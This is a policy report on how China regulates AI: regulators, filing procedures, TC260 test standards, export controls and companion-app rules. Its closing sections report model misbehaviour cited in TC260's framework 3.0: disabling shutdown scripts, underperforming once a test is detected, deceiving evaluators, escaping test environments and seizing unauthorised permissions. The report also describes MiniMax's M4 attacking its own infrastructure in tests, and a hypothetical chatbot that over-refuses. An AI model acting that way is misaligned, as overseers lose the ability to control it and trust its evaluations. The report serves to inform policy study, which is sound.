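# Who regulates AI in China: the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Commerce and the planning commission

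## The bodies that govern AI in China and the powers each can use

China has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) and no general AI law. Three bodies hold the powers that matter most to an AI company. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, decides which AI services companies may offer to the Chinese public. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers foreign trade, controls which AI technology can be exported. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planning body, promotes the industry, coordinates AI policy among ministries and houses the office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the police and the state security service have narrower roles.

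A developer releasing a powerful model faces these powers one at a time. In December 2026 the Chinese start-up MiniMax unveiled M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, relayed the company's test results, in which M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness, found serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public release and reserved them for a few research institutions in China.

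Ma says the company chose this course itself. Which authority could have imposed it depends on what MiniMax does with the model. If it offers M4 to the Chinese public as a chatbot, it must first complete the CAC's filing procedure. If it licenses M4 to a firm abroad, it deals with MOFCOM. MOFCOM's draft export list would restrict unpublished models of 2 trillion parameters or more, according to the South Reviews magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026). If a foreign company tries to buy MiniMax, the review office inside the NDRC can forbid the purchase.

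Clearance from one of these bodies does not replace clearance from another. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced in October 2026 that MiniMax and its competitor DeepSeek had registered with the authorities and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explained that the registration concerned the transfer of the underlying technology, which Chinese officials treat separately from access to an online service.

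### Party commissions and ministries

China has two parallel hierarchies, the government and the Communist Party. The State Council, headed by the premier, is the central government and includes the ministries. The Party has its own central bodies, including commissions, which are committees of senior leaders that each set direction for the ministries in one policy field. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, places every ministry with a role in AI under a Party commission and locates the real political power in the Party. The commissions seldom draft technical requirements, and almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) and the state planning commission (NDRC), with direction and approval from above. Sheehan warns that outsiders see little of the infighting and that parts of the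 guide are informed speculation.

Official documents sometimes record this approval. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued rules on the ethics review of research. MOST's covering notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), records that the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to them.

The CAC belongs to both the Party and state hierarchies. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, traces it to an office that the State Council set up in 2011 within the propaganda system to manage online content. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a Party leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the Party raised the group to a full commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The official description is "one institution with two nameplates",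 meaning that the same staff are the CAC for state purposes and the commission's office for Party purposes. Regulatory penalties usually carry the state name, while policy papers often carry the Party name, as did a 2024 action plan on standards for digital technology listed by the law firm HSF Kramer.

This arrangement gives the CAC close access to the top leadership. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs the commission. It also makes the regulator hard to hold to account. In 2022 DigiChina found that the CAC did not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual disclosure report required of government agencies, and that no meeting of the commission had ever become publicly known. Yet the commission has the final say under the cybersecurity review rules, so a company under review may be waiting for a decision from a Party body that publishes almost nothing.

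Whereas the CAC is a Party office with a state name, MOST is a state ministry that also does a Party office's work. The 2023 plan for reforming Party and state institutions, *党和国家机构改革方案*, created the Central Science and Technology Commission and assigned its office work to MOST as a whole, while keeping MOST a ministry of the State Council. According to Qian (2023), in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*, the commission reports to the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, and has jurisdiction over the ministry. The same plan also took away some of MOST's old tasks, moving policy on high-technology industry to MIIT.

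The table lists each body's formal superior. Bodies under the State Council also answer informally to a Party commission.

| Body | Answers to | Core task | Strongest formal power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Party) | Regulates online content, data and public AI services | Can keep a generative AI service from the public until it completes filing |
| MOFCOM | State Council | Administers foreign trade | With MOST, can prohibit the export of an AI technology or require a licence |
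| NDRC | State Council | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy | Hosts the office that can forbid a foreign takeover and order the parties to undo it |
| MIIT | State Council | Oversees industry, telecoms and many technical standards | Co-signs the CAC's AI rules; led the 2025 rule on ethics review |
| MOST | State Council; also staffs the Central Science and Technology Commission (Party) | Science strategy and research funding | Writes the export catalogue jointly with MOFCOM |
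| Ministry of Public Security | State Council | Policing | Can detain people where a law provides for it |
| Ministry of State Security | State Council | Intelligence | None specific to AI in the main rules; takes part in tests related to cyber vulnerabilities |

Subordinate bodies do much of the daily work. The CAC has direct authority over TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team (The Diplomat, *In a League of Its Own*, 2023). MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests and certifies AI systems.

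### How the lead changed hands

MOST led AI policy at first. The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, and Sheehan thinks MOST was probably its lead author and certainly led its implementation. The plan set goals up to 2030 but was vague about who should meet them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By 2021 three approaches were competing: ethics principles from MOST, testing and certification from MIIT's think tank, and binding rules from the CAC, which published thirty draft rules for recommendation algorithms that August. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) judged that the CAC clearly had the upper hand. The CAC went on to regulate deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The NDRC gained influence in 2023. After the release of ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United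 States, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments. No public document confirms this, but the NDRC has been the second-listed signatory of key regulations since mid-2023. The 2023 reform also moved several data tasks from the CAC's Party office to a new National Data Administration under the NDRC.

### What each kind of document can compel

A company that receives a Chinese AI document needs to know its legal rank, because the rank limits the penalties it can impose. Two National People's Congress statutes, the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) and the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), set most of the ranking.

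Laws rank highest and are passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or by its Standing Committee, normally after three readings in the Standing Committee's case. The president then signs the order promulgating them. A law may create any administrative penalty, and only a law may create one that takes away a person's freedom. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law give the CAC most of its authority. China does not yet have an AI law. The State Council's 2023 work plan listed preparations for one, but *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, reports no official draft up to December 2025 and no clear timetable.

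State Council regulations come next, and are issued by an order that the premier signs. They may create any kind of penalty except detention, including fines, confiscation, loss of a licence and closure of a business. If a law already sets penalties for the same conduct, the regulation must stay within the types and range of penalty in that law. One of these State Council regulations, on the import and export of technology, underlies MOFCOM's controls.

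Most Chinese AI rules rank one step lower, as departmental measures issued by the CAC or a ministry, often with co-signatories. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI services are the best-known example. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that lawyers call this method "small-incision" legislation, meaning a narrow rule for each technology or use, based on the existing data and cybersecurity laws. A ministry may use such measures to spell out penalties that a law or State Council regulation already provides. Where no such law or regulation exists, it can create only light penalties, such as a warning, public criticism or a fine below a ceiling set by the State Council. An order to close an AI business must therefore be based on a higher-ranking law or regulation.

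The legal status of the CAC's measures was also in doubt, because ordinary departmental rules come from State Council agencies and the CAC is formally a Party institution. In 2022 DigiChina pointed to wording in the Personal Information Protection Law that seemed to treat "CAC provisions" as a separate category. The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law extended rule-making power to bodies that a law designates, which appears to resolve the question in the CAC's favour.

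Under Article 16 of the penalty law, official documents ranking below departmental measures and equivalent local rules cannot create penalties. MOFCOM's requirement to register certain AI exports, in force since 16 October 2026, is set out in an announcement that names no penalty. Any punishment for ignoring it would therefore have to come from the trade law or the technology regulation behind the announcement.

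Technical standards also fall below that line, though many have force in practice. Mandatory national standards are coded GB, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, and recommended ones are coded GB/T, such as the basic security requirements for generative AI services. CMS notes that recommended standards do not bind companies in principle, but that companies commonly use them to judge whether they comply. A regulator can give a recommended standard more force by testing services against it before allowing them to launch.

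Policy plans and guidelines direct officials more than companies. Examples include the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which promote the use of AI across the economy, and the guidelines on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued together in May 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes the agent guidelines. Companies cannot violate these documents as they can a binding rule, but they can lose funding or favour by ignoring them. The documents also indicate what the next binding rules will probably cover.

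The lowest step is an informal instruction, in which an official calls or meets a company to ask for something that no written rule requires. The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi suggests that a regulator can back such a request with its formal powers over almost everything else the company does. According to DigiChina, the CAC asked DiDi in 2021 to postpone its share listing in New York until after a cybersecurity review. Chinese rules at the time did not require approval for the listing, and DiDi went ahead, raising US$4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened its first-ever cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps and, on 10 July, published a draft rule that would make such reviews compulsory before many foreign listings. The review lasted more than a year, although the normal limit was three and a half months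 even in contested cases, and ended in a fine of US$1.2 billion for breaches of the three data laws. The CAC withheld the full decision, citing national security. DigiChina infers that politics may have counted for more than data security.

### Four acts that the rules keep apart

Releasing an AI model can involve four acts, and the authorities differ from act to act. Much confusion about Chinese AI controls comes from treating release as one event.

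The draft export list has two thresholds for AI models, 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, and Rong reports that crossing either is enough. Parameters are the values that a model learns from data during training, and their number is the size of the finished model. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used in training. A common approximation for it is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters on every token reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, and only that share counts towards compute, so a model can cross the parameter threshold while staying far below the compute threshold. With 50 billion parameters in use and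 30 trillion tokens, training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, however large the whole model is.

Chinese rules affect AI training mainly through data requirements and ethics review. The trial measures on AI ethics, as summarised by CMS, apply to development itself. They single out, among other things, models that can mobilise the public or steer opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems meant for settings with safety risks.

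Offering a service means running the model on computers the provider controls and letting other people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). The provider keeps the model and can change it, filter its answers or switch it off. The CAC regulates these services when they are offered to the public in China.

Publishing open weights means posting the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot recall them, and the copies work without any service that a regulator could suspend. The controls in Announcement No. 48 of MOFCOM and MOST (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, but they appear to cover a first release. In MOFCOM's published answers to reporters (2026), a spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the kinds of technology export that would qualify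 for automatic licences, which implies that the ministry regards it as an export. The announcement's list of cases that need registration does not mention open release by name, but DeepSeek and MiniMax registered anyway, if the CCTV-affiliated account is right.

Transferring technology abroad means giving a foreign party ownership or use of the technology itself. Announcement No. 48 requires registration when a company sells its rights in a listed technology to a party abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and MOFCOM may add other cases by notice. For large models, the spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology leaves China. Once the revised list takes effect, installing a restricted model on servers overseas would count as an export, with easier terms for a company that uses its own cloud there, but answering a foreign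 customer's queries over an API would not, even if the same model produces the answers.

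## The Cyberspace Administration's control over public AI services

The CAC gains its main power over an AI model when a company offers the model as a service to the public in mainland China. This power comes from the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. In the English text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 2 covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC". It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public".

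A company may therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing anything under these measures. The law firm Han Kun (2023) read the scope clause the same way when the measures came out. The M4 capabilities that MiniMax reserved for a few research institutions probably need no filing either, because those institutions are not the general public.

Once a service exists, the CAC's authority also covers training. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data and base models, and Article 19 requires them to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors who ask. Article 22 counts companies that offer their models through an API as providers. If a service based outside mainland China breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify other authorities, which can take technical measures such as blocking it.

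On paper, the duty to file covers fewer services than the measures as a whole. Article 17 imposes it on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The CAC and the police ministry used the same phrase in 2018, in rules for forums, chat groups, live streaming and any other online service that gives people a channel for their opinions or can move them to act together. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that officials applied the phrase to practically every chatbot and image generator open to the public. Some people in the industry told Bit Wise that the requirement also covered products meant only for business customers.

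### How a company files a service

The measures contain almost nothing about procedure, which officials developed in practice. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, sets out the steps.

The company first gets the filing form from its provincial CAC office. It then assesses its model and writes a security assessment report. It submits the report with the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules that its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also gives officials access to the API and two kinds of test account, one with the service's added content filters on and one with them off, so that officials can see what the model produces by itself and how much the filters catch.

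The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the company passes, the provincial office forwards the case to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to start the filing again. If it passes, it receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list on its website.

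Practice may vary by province. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, others said that the offices only forwarded the papers to Beijing, and several lawyers said that the CAC had handed testing to outside agencies. The CAC had published nothing about the content of the official tests. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security, the official aim of keeping forbidden content out of a service, was the top priority.

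Companies easily confuse filing with two other procedures. Algorithm registration dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and still applies alongside filing, so many companies complete both. App registration is a simpler procedure for apps that directly call a model already covered by another filing.

| | Algorithm registration | Filing of a generative AI service | App registration |
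|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Services whose algorithms can shape opinion or mobilise people | Public generative AI services with the same potential | Apps that call an already filed model |
| Who handles it | CAC, through a national online system | Provincial CAC office, then the central CAC | Local CAC office |
| Security assessment report | A self-assessment of the algorithm | Required | Not required |
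| Difficulty | Largely a formality, according to Bit Wise | Often several rounds of testing | Fewer documents, but test accounts still required |
| What the company receives | Algorithm filing number | Model filing number | Launch number |

### Notice or permission

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means placing something on record, and the legal text fits that meaning. Article 17 refers providers to the 2022 algorithm rules, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Article 23 separately covers permits, which other laws and State Council regulations may require.

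Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing in practice. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by "withholding their official acceptance" until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The two accounts may describe different procedures. Zhang's lawyers could have been referring to apps built on filed models, while Sheehan's description matches the filing of a model itself.

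For a company with its own model, the evidence supports Sheehan's view. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company must pass two reviews to get a filing number, and Bit Wise concluded that officials could keep a product offline until its content controls satisfied them. Formal refusals are hard to find because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, in some cases for a long time. The number of unlisted models is also a poor measure of refusals. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had completed filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

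The best-known delay is Apple's. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported in July that the company would offer its AI features with the Chinese firms Baidu and Alibaba. The same day, the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily listed Apple Intelligence among seven on-device phone models that had passed filing. The CAC's figures for July and August, relayed in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), also show seven such services. Tim Cook did not confirm the approval until 15 October, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). By then Apple had faced years of regulatory delay, according to The News International's *Tim Cook announces major Apple Intelligence update for China* (2026), and a test version was due later that month. Finding Chinese partners may account for part of the wait,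 and the three months between the filing and Cook's announcement suggest that other obstacles remained after the filing.

Most applicants are Chinese, and the CAC lets many services through. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps up to 31 October 2026. In August 2024 there were 190 filed models. Growth has shifted towards app registration, the lighter route. In May and June 2026 the CAC added 120 filings and local offices added 68 app registrations, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In September and October there were 133 new filings and 224 app registrations. Filing thus works as permission for those who build models, while most newcomers now avoid the full procedure by building on a model that has already passed.

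### The tests in the current standard

TC260 wrote the tests that companies use for their self-assessments. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses. TC260's earlier document, which is in the AGORA database as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already directed providers to submit an assessment report when they filed.

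The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography and spreading false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets.
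- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical information or psychological counselling, where seriously inaccurate or useless answers count as risks too.

None of the 31 names cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and may not train on any source that exceeds 5 percent. It then filters the remaining data. In the reference method for checking the result, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images,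 and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that portion must be clean.

To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software grades the answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so the company cannot reach 90 percent by filtering a weak model's answers. The standard recommends giving the filter a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updating it weekly.

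Two further question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The other contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent. This second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics would fail.

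The standard's main requirements include the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate, while the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. The whole standard is formally a recommendation. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

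### An invented model goes through the tests

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou builds Heron, a text chatbot in Chinese and English. The company samples 5,000 documents from each of three possible data sources. A news archive has 90 bad documents, or 1.8 percent, and passes. A discussion forum has 310, or 6.2 percent, so the company does not collect it. A set of video transcripts has 220, or 4.4 percent, so the company collects it, but a second sample taken afterward has 265, or 5.3 percent, so the company cannot use the transcripts for training either.

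The company filters the remaining 500 million documents. Its staff check 4,000 of them and find 130 bad ones, under the standard's limit of 160. Software then checks 50 million and flags 600,000, under the limit of one million, so the data pass. A dataset of this size that only just met the 98 percent minimum could still contain about ten million bad documents.

Heron then answers the test questions. Staff check 1,000 answers and find 84 bad ones, a pass rate of 91.6 percent. Software checks a separate 1,000 and finds 107, a pass rate of 89.3 percent. Heron fails because both rates must reach 90 percent. The company trains it to be more careful, and the rates rise to 93.8 and 92.9 percent.

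The retraining has made Heron too cautious. It now refuses 291 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, above the minimum of 285, but it also refuses 21 of the 300 that it should answer, and the maximum is 15. The start-up retrains it once more. Heron now refuses 288 of the first set and 12 of the second, and its answers still pass at 92 percent, so the start-up can write its report and submit the model to the provincial office.

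Heron could pass its self-assessment despite a serious weakness, because the 90 percent requirement applies to all the risks together. If its bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about inciting subversion, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. Heron could answer all 25 badly and lose only 2.5 percentage points. Officials who care most about political content therefore have good reason to run their own tests, which a company might fail even after passing its self-assessment.

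### Labels and AI companions

The CAC's control continues after launch. Article 12 of the interim measures requires providers to label generated images and video. More detailed labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text and audio. They require both a label that users can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn viewers about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. The mandatory standard on labelling sets the technical format.

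Rules on human-like AI followed in 2026. The CAC and four other bodies published interim measures on 10 April, and these took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are outside their scope. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client alert by the law firm, goes through the main duties:

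- Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
- They may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into decisions that harm them.
- When a user appears to be at risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
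- Users who show signs of addiction must see a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- Providers need the user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law allows it.

A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial offices review the reports every year. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and must act against apps that break the rules, up to removing them. This makes the stores a second check on providers, with their own reasons to be strict. The CAC's figures for September and October 2026 include one newly filed human-like service.

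Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at Rimon Law, sees the measures as part of a shift in Chinese AI rules from broad principles to detailed duties based on risk.

### Penalties and enforcement

The direct penalties in the CAC's AI rules are light, as expected given the rules' low legal rank. Article 21 of the interim measures first applies the penalties in the data and cybersecurity laws. Where those laws set no penalty, authorities can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The measures on human-like AI add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000) for serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

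Such fines matter little to a large company, much less than losing access to users, which the CAC can cut off in several ways. The fine against DiDi also shows that fines can be much larger when the regulator can rely on a statute.

The early cases concerned access to AI services. According to Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, authorities told Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. That summer, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, Apple removed about a hundred ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. The store's message to developers, reproduced in Han Kun's August 2023 analysis, cited the existing deepfake rules and the lack of a licence to operate in China. Because a single store could remove all the apps, the authorities did not have to pursue each developer.

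By 2025 the CAC was working on a larger scale. In April it began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included "undressing" tools, missing labels and services that had skipped filing. In June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of content and led to action against about 3,700 accounts. These totals are the regulator's own and combine small violations with serious ones. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says enforcement intensified again in 2026, mainly because of the labelling duties and new rules for particular sectors. More enforcement activity does not necessarily mean heavier penalties.

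### Whether the rules protect the public or the industry

Zhang argues that China's AI rules, including the interim measures, offer "little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly help the industry. She bases this on what legal scholars call the expressive power of law, the idea that a law can change behaviour through the message it sends, even without strict enforcement. In her account, the interim measures showed investors and companies that the state wanted generative AI to grow, and gave ministries, local governments and companies a common plan.

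Zhang gives several reasons why the state would regulate AI companies leniently. It invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls have made it more anxious to keep up, and a weak economy has made it wary of burdening business. Harms such as job losses and discrimination have not yet threatened political stability. She warns that this leniency could let regulation fall so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow.

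Much in the rules supports her. Articles 5 and 6 of the interim measures encourage innovation, shared computing resources and the opening of public data, and the final text was milder than the April 2023 draft. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the TC260 standard that their own services must meet. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost to companies. The state news agency Xinhua reported that even the 2026 measures on human-like AI encourage providers to expand into child care and companionship for the elderly. It quoted a law professor who called the measures an opportunity for the industry to upgrade.

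The filing requirement is harder to fit into Zhang's account. She describes the security assessment before launch as a licensing requirement, which she believes no other country had imposed on such services. A state that only wanted to encourage companies would have little reason to test their models repeatedly and hold back the ones that gave the wrong answers. She attributes this strictness to the leadership's fear of losing control over public discussion. The state can therefore enforce its political rules strictly and still do little to protect the public.

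The TC260 standard suggests that control over public AI services is largely concerned with political content and discrimination. Of the 1,130 questions needed to meet the minimum for every risk, 850 concern these two groups of risks. Invasion of privacy and danger to a person's health need only 20 each. The minimum keyword coverage and the bank of questions to refuse cover only the political and discrimination groups.

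The rules and enforcement since 2025 weaken Zhang's argument more than anything in the 2023 interim measures. The CAC's campaign targeted undressing tools, which mainly hurt private individuals. The rules on AI companions go further, because they restrict features that earn providers money, such as long sessions and emotional attachment. Zhang's paper predates both. Its verdict on the interim measures still looks largely right, but it no longer describes Chinese AI regulation as a whole. How much the companion rules protect users will depend on whether provincial offices suspend popular services that break them, since a fine of at most 200,000 yuan is unlikely to deter a company with millions of paying users.

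## Who tests models for dangers beyond forbidden content

The CAC's content tests check what a model says, so they do not show whether it has dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Those require separate tests. In a hacking test, for example, examiners might give the model a computer system with known flaws and count how many it exploits. A small chatbot that could not break into anything can fail the content test for repeating rumours about Party leaders, while a powerful coding model that can write working attack code may answer every political question as the CAC wishes.

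Testing for deception and loss of human control requires a different method, because the danger is what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Examiners might give a model a task and access to the script that will shut it down, then watch whether it edits the script. Such tests are unreliable because a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

Chinese rules require content tests before a public chatbot can launch. As of December 2026, no public rule appears to require developers to test models for hacking ability, help with biological weapons, deception or loss of control before release, and none appears to set a score that would block release. But several state bodies run such tests or are drafting standards for them.

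### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers), so translators have to choose between them. When TC260 issued its first list of AI risks in 2024, its own English title was "AI Safety Governance Framework", but Xinhua, the state news agency, called it a "security" framework in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Sheehan avoids the choice by writing "Safety/Security" in the name of the committee's AI working group.

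Officials use the word *anquan* broadly. The *anquan* assessment that a company submits for CAC filing mostly concerns content. The Ministry of State Security has the same word in its name. The current version of TC260's framework lists models that deceive their examiners as an *anquan* risk inherent to AI, and the same chapter lists foreign governments cutting off China's chip supply.

The breadth of the term *anquan* makes it unclear who is responsible for what. An official in charge of "AI *anquan*" may handle censorship, data protection, defence against hackers or control over the models themselves. Several bodies can claim responsibility for AI *anquan*, and each can leave the hardest part to another. A company's announcement that its model has passed an *anquan* assessment also doesn't show whether anyone tested the model's ability to hack.

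According to Sheehan, the CAC spent most of the past five years on the political risks of models. Over roughly the last two years, it and its subordinate bodies have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. Version 1.0 already mentioned that AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and that in an extreme case it might develop self-awareness beyond human control. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, described version 1.0 as closer to a declaration of goals and principles.

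TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, jointly produced Version 2.0, which dates from September 2025. It kept the first version's structure but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them by severity, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treated the document as evidence of what technical experts and policy advisers in China think, which is not the same as a decision by the leadership. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website, relayed by China Daily, that the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

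TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The participants included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, and other research institutes and companies.

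TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is blunter about extreme risks than a reader of the CAC's content rules might expect. The preface warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people might become unable to predict and control the technology's speed and direction. The framework's principles include a call for research on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The same passage makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", so the framework does not present safety as a reason to slow down.

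According to the chapter on models, a model trying to complete a task may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. A one-off test before launch would therefore be weak protection even if China made it compulsory.

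TC260 identifies weaknesses in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Users of an open model can remove or weaken its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Version 3.0 also addresses people who download open models. In a state broadcaster interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer described prohibited acts and red lines for downloading and using these models, though the document is voluntary. Binding limits may come later. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reported signs in mid-2026 that Beijing might regulate open models according to their level of risk, while continuing to support their release.

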